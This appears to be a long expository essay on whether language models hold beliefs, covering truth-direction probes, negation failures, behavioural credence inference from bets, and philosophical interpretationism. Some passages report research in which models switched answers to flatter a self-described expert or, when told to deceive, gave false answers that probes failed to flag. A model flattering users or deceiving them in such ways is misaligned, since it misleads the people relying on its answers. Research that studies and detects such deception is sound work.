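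That method needs people to label the statements. Burns and colleagues avoided labels by pairing each statement with its negation. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" the probability *q* and "Paris is not in France" the probability *r*. If the probe tracks truth, *q* + *r* should be 1. A probe that always gave one half would also meet this condition, so the method rewards confident answers too. It still doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that swapped the two answers would be just as consistent. More seriously, adding "not" reverses many properties besides truth, such as whether most people believe the statement.

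Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on negated sentences and found that neither was reliable. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60% once the set included negations. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The original training data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly".

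Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler data and with interventions. They wrote thousands of unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions of many of them. To find where a model might store information about truth, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ended with the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and asked for a verdict. They then pasted its activations, one position and layer at a time, into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". The activations that moved the answer towards "TRUE" were over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and over the last word of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Those at the end of the statement were the interesting ones because they could carry a verdict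 on the whole statement.

In that third group, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones to get a truth direction. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models they studied. They also added a direction from the city statements to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it from the activations for true ones. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse). In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from both affirmative and negated city statements had an effect of 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse.

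One of Marks and Tegmark's control conditions makes these numbers harder to interpret. They built another direction from text that made no factual claims, using the difference between likely and unlikely last words. This direction was a poor guide to truth overall, but it still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment. True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones, which may explain part of the effect. Marks and Tegmark say they don't know why the direction worked so well.

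### Why negation breaks a probe

Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negated sentences by fitting two directions instead of one. Let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. After subtracting the average for the topic, they approximate the activations as

*t* × *g* + *t* × *p* × *s*

where *g* and *s* are two directions. Along *g*, true sentences are always on the same side. Along *s*, the sides swap when the sentence contains "not". It helps to see what *t* × *p* amounts to:

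| Sentence | *t* | *p* | *t* × *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column is 1 whenever the sentence mentions both Paris and France. So *s* could just be a direction that tracks whether two things go together. Marks and Tegmark had suspected that such a direction was interfering with their probes.

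A linear probe on these activations gives a score of *a* × *t* + *b* × *t* × *p*, where *a* and *b* depend on how far the probe points along *g* and *s*. The score is (*a* + *b*) × *t* for affirmative sentences and (*a* − *b*) × *t* for negated ones. Training on affirmative sentences therefore fixes only the sum *a* + *b*, and probes with the same sum do equally well on the training data. Suppose the sum is 2. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the probe also works on negated sentences. If *a* = *b* = 1, every negated sentence scores 0 and the probe is at chance. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, the probe misclassifies every negated sentence.

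For probes built from averages, as Marks and Tegmark's were, we can say which case will occur. The average true affirmative sentence is at *g* + *s* and the average false one at −*g* − *s*, so the probe points along *g* + *s*. Its score for a negated sentence is then

*t* × (*g* − *s*) · (*g* + *s*) = *t* × (|*g*|² − |*s*|²)

The probe works on negations if *g* is longer than *s*, is at chance if they are equally long, and gives reversed answers if *s* is longer.

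Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three cases in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfectly reversed one gets 0. Probes trained on affirmative sentences scored close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them by the middle layers. In layer 7, the direction that depends on "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. After that, the general direction explained more than the other. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in processing where the model represents that Paris goes with France but has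 only partly processed "not".

The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of sentence, which forces the probe to find values with *a* larger than *b*. With such training, Bürger and colleagues' method was about 94% accurate on new topics and only slightly less accurate on German translations. But this doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even after training on other negated sentences. Perhaps *a* was close to zero in the models they used, so a probe would have had to compute the truth from the association and the word "not".

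### How far truth probes generalize

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that when probes fail on negated sentences, the cause is the model rather than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success, and this is a lenient standard. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how much processing was complete at the layer chosen for each.

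Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.0, while probes trained on a copy of the model with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes did not create the distinction between true and false sentences themselves.

Probes did worse on more complicated sentences. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which require comparing only two facts, scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about truth that the first probe missed. Probes for arithmetic also got worse quickly as sums went from one operation to three.

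The best truth direction also depended on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best direction was nearly at right angles to the one for the statement alone. They tested only small models, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks (2025)* reports a similar result for whether a model's own answers are correct, rather than whether statements in its input are true. Probes transferred between datasets of factual questions but often failed elsewhere, and probes for different tasks relied on almost separate sets of activations.

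Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that two probes at right angles to each other can still give almost the same scores. The activations they studied, in Llama-3.3-70B, had 8,192 numbers per position but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ in all the other dimensions with little effect on their scores. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the activations varied along it, the similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would do on the other's data (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity).

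Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, on two sets of lies. In one set, the model had changed its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialized truth directions.

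The joint probe's success is limited evidence for a general truth direction, because the probe could succeed without one. Suppose a model represented truth about cities and truth about numbers along two perpendicular directions. A probe pointing halfway between them would classify both kinds of sentence, although no state in the model represented truth in general. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility to explain why their general direction didn't improve the model's answers.

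### Four standards for a belief

Many directions predict truth to some extent, so researchers need a way to decide whether any of them counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

*Accuracy* means that the beliefs we identify in a model should mostly be true when the model ought to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its successes, and false beliefs would rarely explain them. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but we wouldn't assume the same about monetary policy. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, since training a model on false text could deceive it, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

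Truth probes easily meet this standard for simple facts. Their failures on long sums are harder to judge because Poulis and colleagues did not check which of these problems the models could solve. If a small model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) without writing anything down, it has no belief about the answer for a probe to find, so the poor scores could reflect either a bad probe or the lack of a belief.

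Accuracy alone is too weak a requirement, since Azaria and Mitchell's classifier met it. *Coherence* requires the marker to reverse when a sentence is negated, to work on combinations such as "A and B", and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If a model seemed to believe that seven is larger than two but not that two is smaller than seven, it would be hard to say what it believed. Marks and Tegmark found this problem in LLaMA-2-13B, where the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B version, the two directions agreed.

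Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on single statements worked on sentences with "and", but less well on sentences with "or" for some topics. But an AUROC above chance doesn't show that a probe's scores are coherent. AUROC compares true and false sentences within one set, so a probe could score perfectly on both affirmative and negated sentences while needing a different threshold for each. Bürger and colleagues had to adjust the threshold in this way. AUROC also doesn't test whether the score for "A and B" is ever higher than the score for "A", which would be incoherent if the scores were degrees of belief.

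Herrmann and Levinstein say that the *uniformity* requirement is meant to help the people studying the model. If one method of reading the marker works for cities, numbers and job candidates, we can use it on questions whose answers we don't know. A model that tracked truth differently for every topic might have beliefs in some sense, but we could not find them. The results on new kinds of sentence only partly meet this standard. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false sentences separated in later layers when the sentences were more complex. A rule that predicted which layer to read would still count as uniform, because uniformity doesn't require a single direction at a single layer.

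The last standard, *use*, requires the marker to influence the output as a belief would. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are the best evidence for this, but their prompts asked the model to label statements as true or false, and beliefs affect much more than such labels. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, the state was affecting its advice as a belief would. Such tests are hard to design in general because what a belief leads to depends on goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would use them very differently.

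Ying and colleagues tested the use standard on 1,024 factual questions with a smaller Llama model. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specialized directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while steering along the general one lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction came partly from the data on agreeing with users, which may have made it less suitable for factual questions. Still, the direction that came closest to meeting the uniformity standard did worse on use than most of the specialized ones. No direction in these experiments has met all four standards.

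### Can a state be partly a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein treat the standards as matters of degree. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. This makes sense for coherence, since people's beliefs are also somewhat inconsistent and we still call them beliefs. It is also reasonable for use, because a state can have more or less influence on what a model does.

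But a state can do well on one standard and badly on another, as the general and specialized directions did. The account has no way to weigh the standards against each other, so it may often be impossible to say which of two states is more like a belief. Uniformity also depends on the methods researchers have, so a better probe could make a state count as more of a belief without any change in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein can accept this, because they are asking when it is fruitful to treat a state as a belief. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about what the model believes, independent of our tools, will want to drop uniformity or treat it only as a convenience.

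Treating belief as a matter of degree also doesn't help much to determine what a state represents. A state that tracks what most people believe will agree with the truth on nearly every sentence in a typical dataset. It may accurately represent popular opinion, and its high rate of agreement with the truth doesn't make it close to being a belief in each claim.

### What else might the probe be tracking?

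Researchers can only train and test probes on claims whose truth is settled, and such claims tend to be widely repeated, accepted by experts and suitable for an encyclopedia. Marks and Tegmark admit that their data can't distinguish truth from common belief.

They did rule out the simplest version of this alternative, in which the probe measures how probable the text is. In LLaMA-2-70B, negated statements about cities tended to be less probable when they were true (a correlation of −0.63). For example, the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. Probes for likely text did worse than chance on these negated statements, while truth probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements did well.

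The probe might still be tracking popular belief rather than truth. Researchers could test this with misconceptions, such as the claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and with obscure facts. The model would need to know the right answers, which researchers could check by questioning it in several ways. Otherwise, a high score for a misconception might mean only that the model believes it and the probe has correctly detected that belief. Comparisons between large random numbers would also help, because nobody has ever written most of them down.

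Expert opinion is harder to separate from truth, because we rely on experts to find out what is true. An expert would also get the comparisons of random numbers right. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers control what a model learns from, so one could train a small model on an invented world in which people described as experts keep saying that a certain metal sinks, while many ordinary reports describe it floating. If the model relied on the reports when predicting what happens to an object made of that metal, one could check whether the probe's output matched the reports or the experts' claims. Real models would need a similar test, perhaps with evidence in the prompt that refutes an accepted claim.

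A third possibility is that the probe tracks what the writer of the text would assert. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take this seriously in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements along a linear direction, because this helped it predict what came next. For such a model, a false sentence is a sign that the writer is unreliable and will probably write more falsehoods. A state that developed for this purpose could be about the sentence, the writer or both.

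Ying and colleagues' results on fiction also support this interpretation. Their probes treated "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" much like a fact about the world. A probe that detects beliefs about the real world should not do that, unless we read the sentence as short for "in the story, Frodo carried the One Ring". But a well-informed author would assert both the sentence about Frodo and the fact about the world.

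The dishonest-person prompt separates the two readings more directly. It sets up a speaker who is expected to make false statements, so the dataset counts *true* statements as the lies. A probe for literal truth should therefore rank nearly everything backwards and score close to 0, while a probe for what the speaker would assert should score close to 1. The ordinary probes scored near 0.55, which fits neither reading.

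One possible explanation is that the probe's score combines a sentence's truth with what the speaker would say. Let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, let *d* be 1 for an honest speaker and −1 for a dishonest one, and suppose the score is *a* × *t* + *c* × *t* × *d*. With an honest speaker the score is (*a* + *c*) × *t*, so ordinary data can't separate the two parts. With a dishonest speaker it is (*a* − *c*) × *t*, which is zero if the parts are equally strong. This is a guess, but one could test it by attributing the same sentences to an encyclopedia, a habitual liar and a sincere believer in a flat Earth, and estimating *a* and *c* separately at each layer. According to Ying and colleagues, Long and others found that when a model is instructed to deceive, probes follow the answer it was told to give rather than the true one. That would make *c* larger than *a* in those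 cases. It would also leave open whether the state belongs to the model or to the dishonest character it is playing.

In the other set of lies, the model may instead have changed its mind. Ying and colleagues first asked it questions in science and mathematics, and treated its answers as its real beliefs. They then asked again, adding a biography of the user, who might have a doctorate in mathematics and prefer another answer. When the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie, but changing one's mind because an expert disagrees isn't lying. If the user had persuaded the model, a good belief probe should have treated the new answer as true, and so scored near chance at spotting these "lies". A probe trained on these cases could pick them out, but it might have been detecting agreement with the user. To separate persuasion from flattery, one could ask the model to use the answer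 in a later calculation, or to advise a second person who hadn't expressed a view. Even then, the model might only be accepting the user's answer for the length of the conversation, which many philosophers distinguish from believing it.

### Belief without an internal marker

All of this assumes that a belief is something we could find inside the model. Interpretationists, who attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour, reject that assumption. Decision theory doesn't require it either, because if someone's preferences between gambles are consistent enough, we can work out their beliefs and desires from those preferences. For most of history, people successfully attributed beliefs to one another without knowing anything about brains.

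Some beliefs also seem to have no representation of their own. Most people believe that no giraffe has ever been prime minister of Canada, and believed it before anyone mentioned it. They probably didn't have a sentence about giraffes stored somewhere with the tag "true", but they would have denied that a giraffe had held the office, and would have been surprised by evidence that one had. Truth probes can't find beliefs of this sort, because researchers have to put a sentence into the model before there are any activations to read. At best, the probes detect a judgement that the model makes as it processes the sentence. The effect of adding "Is the following correct?" may even arise because the model makes a different kind of judgement, or a fuller one, when the prompt asks for it.

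Herrmann and Levinstein accept that belief doesn't require an internal representation in general. They look for one in language models because they think the models' behaviour provides too little evidence of belief. In their view, models produce only text, don't plan far ahead and may have no preferences. That argument is weaker for models that now work as agents, using tools and making many choices over long tasks.

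Behaviour also plays a large role in Herrmann and Levinstein's account. Suppose a probe indicated that a model believed a bridge was safe, but the model sent every lorry by another route, warned drivers about the bridge and recommended repairs, with no sign of any motive except getting the lorries across. An interpretationist would say the model believed the bridge was unsafe. Herrmann and Levinstein would have to say that the state the probe had found failed their standard of use and was therefore a poor candidate for the model's belief.

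## Beliefs inferred from a model's answers alone

An interpretationist infers beliefs from behaviour, and so would settle the case of the bridge by watching where the lorries go. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) apply this approach experimentally, using only a model's answers and not its activations. From some of the model's answers about a case, they infer one hidden number between 0 and 1, which they read as a degree of belief. They then check whether that number predicts the model's other answers about the same case.

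### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second comes from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads what one player has seen so far and considers whether another player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads about the two conditions of a social science experiment and considers which one produced the higher average response.

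Each case comes with 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the unknown is, as a number, as a range, or in words such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 ask for a decision between two options, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the standard for deciding to the model, and the other 12 specify it in one of three ways:

- a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%"
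- the cost of missing a real case compared with the cost of a false alarm
- a bet that wins 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event is real and loses 1 point if it isn't

The three framings match. A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 gains points on average when the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1), so the four bets correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

This design avoids two old problems. We usually have to infer someone's beliefs and desires together, but here the prompt specifies what counts as a good outcome. It also doesn't matter that a language model has no use for winnings, because the model is asked only whether it would *recommend* the bet.

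Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*. The reported probability scatters around *z*, which gives *z* its scale. For each decision prompt, the chance of a "yes" depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*), with β > 0

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The constant α reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and β how sharply its answer depends on *z*. Smolin and Wilder also assume that the 16 answers are independent once *z* is fixed, so *z* must account for any correlation between them. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on about 80% of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest.

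Requiring β to be positive matters because it limits how *z* can relate to the answers. Without any limit, one number would always be enough, because a number with unlimited decimal places could store all 16 answers in its digits. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with unrestricted mappings from activations to algorithms.

### From a credence of 0.7 to a bet

Suppose a model reads a Werewolf transcript and puts the probability that Jamie is a werewolf at 0.7. The method would infer a range of values for *z* from this single noisy report, but for simplicity we take *z* to be exactly 0.7. A bet that wins *r* points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses 1 otherwise is then worth 0.7*r* − 0.3 points on average. For *r* = 2 this is 1.1, so the model should recommend the bet, and the other three bets are even better. To make it refuse, we would need worse stakes, such as winning 1 point or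 losing 3, which is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average.

How confident this prediction should be depends on β. To predict answers to prompts of an unfamiliar kind, Smolin and Wilder use a version of the formula that includes the threshold τ:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × (logit(*z*) − logit(τ))

With α = 0 and β = 2, the model would recommend the bet with *r* = 2 about 96% of the time, and the bet that wins 1 or loses 3 about 38% of the time. With β = 10, these figures become almost 100% and about 8%.

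The experiment had no bets like the second one, since its highest threshold was 33.3%. A model that follows the instructions should accept all four bets whether its credence is 0.4 or 0.95, so the only decision that could distinguish these credences is the one without a stated standard. The bets are better at distinguishing low credences. At 0.15, for example, a model should accept the bets that win 9 or 19 points and refuse the other two. The bets therefore suit the kidney cases, where 18% of test patients had the disease, better than Werewolf, where 48% of the players in question were werewolves.

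### How well one number predicted the answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and they also inferred it from the decisions to predict the reports. Their main score extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, so guessing would again score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60 to 90% of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

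A harder test used prompts unlike those in the training data. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on two of the three framings and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three kinds of case, then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the ranking was still close to perfect, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance. This is the best evidence in the paper that *z* is more than a curve fitted to familiar questions. The predictions for weaker models got significantly worse.

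Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, hardly improved the predictions. Another test was whether the decisions contained information about the right answer that *z* lacked. If a model's screening recommendations tracked kidney disease better than its inferred belief did, the model would be using information that *z* had missed. In highly capable models, this effect was below 5% on a relative measure.

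For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. So with these models, on these tasks, researchers can mostly ask for the probability directly instead of inferring the belief from other answers.

Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent threshold. Such a model might call an event 60% likely and then refuse a bet on it at two to one. Smolin and Wilder don't take this as proof that it has no belief. If the model is consistently more cautious about bets, α is lower for those prompts, but *z* can still predict which bets it will accept. The method therefore requires a consistent order in the model's answers but allows some flexibility in what its numbers mean. They suggest that it is useful to treat even the weaker models as having degrees of belief,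 though not in the form of probabilities, but elsewhere in the paper they are more doubtful about early models.

The comparison may slightly favor some weaker models, because the analysis left out any case in which one of the 16 answers didn't follow the required format. That removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and almost none for the GPT-5.6 models.

In another experiment, two of the models reasoned about a case before giving a probability. Each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning per case and gave five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The model may have been making up its mind as it wrote, or it may have had no settled opinion until it wrote something down. Averaging *z* over many runs would hide the difference.

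### Solving for Karl's beliefs

Philosophers worked on a more general version of this problem long before language models. Donald Davidson called it radical interpretation: working out what someone means and believes when you don't know their language. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that the interpreter can't start with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, so must work out the meanings and beliefs together. If a stranger says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, an interpreter who takes the word to mean "rabbit" is already assuming that the stranger believes there is a rabbit.

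Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, starts from much more evidence. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what each particle in his head is doing. The task is to "solve for the rest", namely Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. A solution has to satisfy several common-sense principles. Karl should believe roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence. His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and his words should normally express his beliefs.

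Lewis insists that these principles come only from common sense, because adding scientific discoveries would change the subject. So although he counts the inside of Karl's head as evidence, a brain state isn't a belief just because a scientist finds it there. Similarly, a truth direction in a language model would matter only if it helped make sense of the model's behaviour and evidence as a whole.

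Smolin and Wilder solve a very small version of Lewis's problem. They use the answers as evidence, take the desires from the prompt, and solve for *z*. By tying *z* to the reported probability, they also assume that the model's reports normally express its beliefs, as Lewis does for Karl.

Daniel Dennett's version is the intentional stance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics, as with a pot on a stove, or rely on what it was designed to do, as with an alarm clock. We can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Anything we can usefully predict in this third way is an intentional system.

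In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether someone has a belief is an objective fact about their insides, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it is like whether they have talent or style. He doesn't think the second view makes belief merely a matter of taste. *The intentional stance*, a university course page, relates his example of Martians who can predict the stock market by tracking subatomic particles. They could make their predictions without treating us as believers, but they would then miss something about us.

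On views like these, it is correct to attribute a belief to a system if the belief is part of an interpretation that makes the best overall sense of the system, but more than one interpretation may do so. Suppose that in an experiment, a model refuses a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, but accepts one that wins 4. It might have a credence of 0.3 that it will win and weigh points equally, which gives the refused bet an expected value of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. Or it might have a credence of 0.7 and mind losing a point five times as much as it values winning one, which gives the same value, 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.1. On either interpretation, it would accept all of the experiment's larger bets.

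Asking the model for a probability would usually distinguish the competing interpretations, but only if its reports can be trusted. Someone could still defend the interpretation that doesn't fit the answer by supposing that the model always exaggerates. In a blog post, Wilder argues more generally that strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. He concludes that some standard of rationality is unavoidable, even though no person or model fully meets it.

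Philosophers disagree about how much interpretations can differ once every constraint has been applied. Lewis accepted that imperfect people could have several equally good interpretations, because an interpreter can trade the principles off against each other in different ways. But he thought that if two very different interpretations both fitted perfectly, that would only show we hadn't found all the constraints. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson and Dennett as more willing to accept that nothing makes one of the rival interpretations the right one. On that view, there would sometimes be no fact about whether a language model's credence was 0.3 or 0.7.

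### Belief or acceptance?

People also act on claims they don't believe. Someone planning a renovation may budget £5,000 for a repair they expect to cost £3,000, because running out of money would be a disaster. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on for some purpose. Acceptance depends on the situation, so the same person might use the lower figure when chatting with a neighbour. A belief should stay the same across such situations and change only when the evidence changes.

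Friedman and Duede argue that existing probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. An accepted claim influences what a system does, may appear across many subjects, and has to fit with other claims to some extent. A state could therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief quite well and still be an acceptance. The sentences used to train truth probes don't vary in what is at stake, and Friedman and Duede think that designing data that does is a research problem in its own right.

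They would rather start with behaviour and vary the conditions in which it occurs, such as the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available, or the earlier conversation. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions on subjects such as banning single-use plastics and observed related choices, such as which kind of cutlery a model would pick. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

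That experiment shows that context can change what a model says and does, but it wasn't designed to separate belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede want "severe" tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They don't run one for belief and acceptance, but Werewolf would suit one well. Researchers could keep the transcript the same and raise the penalty for eliminating an innocent player. If the model believes to degree 0.7 that Jamie is a werewolf, its vote may change but its estimate shouldn't. They could then keep the penalty the same and add evidence that clears Jamie, which should lower the estimate.

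Smolin and Wilder's experiment already does some of the first part. It varied the stakes, and for capable models a single *z* per case still predicted the decisions well. It probably would not have done so if these models had only a separate acceptance for each set of stakes, with nothing stable behind them. But the stakes were a few points in an imaginary bet, and the main experiment never changed the evidence within a case. Friedman and Duede also caution against assuming that behaviour in one context will carry over to another. A model that advises on bets may treat the same claim differently when it is spending someone's money.

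### Could memorised answers pass the test?

Representationalists object that very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. The best-known example, published by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, is a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. Its replies are as good as a person's, but most people don't think it understands or believes anything.

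A list of answers for Smolin and Wilder's experiment would need only 24,000 entries (1,500 cases with 16 prompts each). The models are very unlikely to have memorised such a list, because many of the questions were new. A model might have memorised the *results* of some published social science experiments, but this is less of a problem, because remembering a result and using it to answer 16 different questions is much like believing it.

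A more realistic worry is that a model has one process for estimating probabilities and another for recommending bets, and that training has made them agree. A single *z* would then predict the model's answers even though no single internal state corresponded to *z*. To test this, researchers could look for activations that correlate with *z*, copy them from a run on a patient with a high *z* into a run on a patient with a low *z*, and see whether the answers to all 16 prompts change together. If only the probability report changed, a representationalist would have good reason to doubt that the model had one belief behind all its answers. Smolin and Wilder say behavioural work like theirs can help by specifying what researchers should look for inside a model.

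Separate processes needn't trouble interpretationists. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* quotes Dennett's view that Martians clever enough to reach Earth would have beliefs and desires "no matter what their internal structure". The lookup list is harder for them to accept. They can reply that no such list could physically exist for conversations of any length, so good behaviour in new situations is strong evidence that a system isn't using one. This reply helps with real machines, but in making it they concede that the internal process could matter in principle.

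### Having beliefs, or being usefully described as having them

A simple calculator could do very well on the kidney cases. It would compute a probability from the patient's age and medical history, print the number on request, and compare it with whatever threshold the bet implied. That one hidden number would predict all its answers. So either the calculator has a belief about the patient, or success on this test isn't enough for belief.

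Some interpretationists would accept the first option. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that under interpretationism, very simple creatures can have beliefs without being conscious or even intelligent.

Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*: we should attribute beliefs and goals only when they explain a range of behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. We can explain them all by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it food. The calculator fails this condition because one formula explains everything it does. A language model may well meet it, but to be sure, we would have to look inside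 the model to check whether an equally simple mechanism explains its answers.

Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting capable models, and acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The experiment by itself supports no stronger conclusion. Inferring that the models have beliefs because they are usefully described as having them requires interpretationism as a further premise. Representationalists would need evidence about the models' internal states in addition to their answers.

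Even an interpretationist should want a wider range of behaviour before calling a model a believer in general. Each case in the experiment concerned one yes-or-no question, but a person's beliefs about a subject also have to fit together. In the paper's sample Werewolf game, the model sees the game from the position of Alex, who knows that two of the six other surviving players are werewolves. Its credences that each of the six is a werewolf should therefore add up to 2. Smolin and Wilder asked only about Jamie. If the six credences added up to 3.5, each might still predict the model's bets on that player, but together they would not form a coherent view of the game.

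## Planning a rhyme: when does a state count as an intention or a goal?

Smolin and Wilder could leave desires out of their calculations because nearly all their decision prompts stated what counted as a good outcome. A model in ordinary use is given no such statement, so researchers have looked inside models for states that function as intentions or goals. They found the best-known candidate in a model that was writing a couplet about a rabbit.

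Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They gave it a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme and make sense. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that Claude more or less wrote such lines one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

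### How circuit tracing works

A sparse autoencoder lists what is active at one place in a model but doesn't show how one item leads to another. To trace those connections, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations it receives. A transcoder instead takes the inputs to the model's feed-forward layers and learns to produce their outputs, using only a few active items from a long list. Lindsey and colleagues call these items features, and the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them across all the layers.

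Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward neurons gives a "replacement model", a simplified copy of Claude that is easier to interpret. The copy makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers calculate how far its activations are from the real ones and add the difference back in:

real feed-forward output = contributions of the active features + error

Nobody can interpret the error, but its size gives some idea of how much the explanation leaves out. The transcoder doesn't replace attention. The researchers record how much weight each attention head gave to each position when the real model processed the prompt, and treat those weights as fixed.

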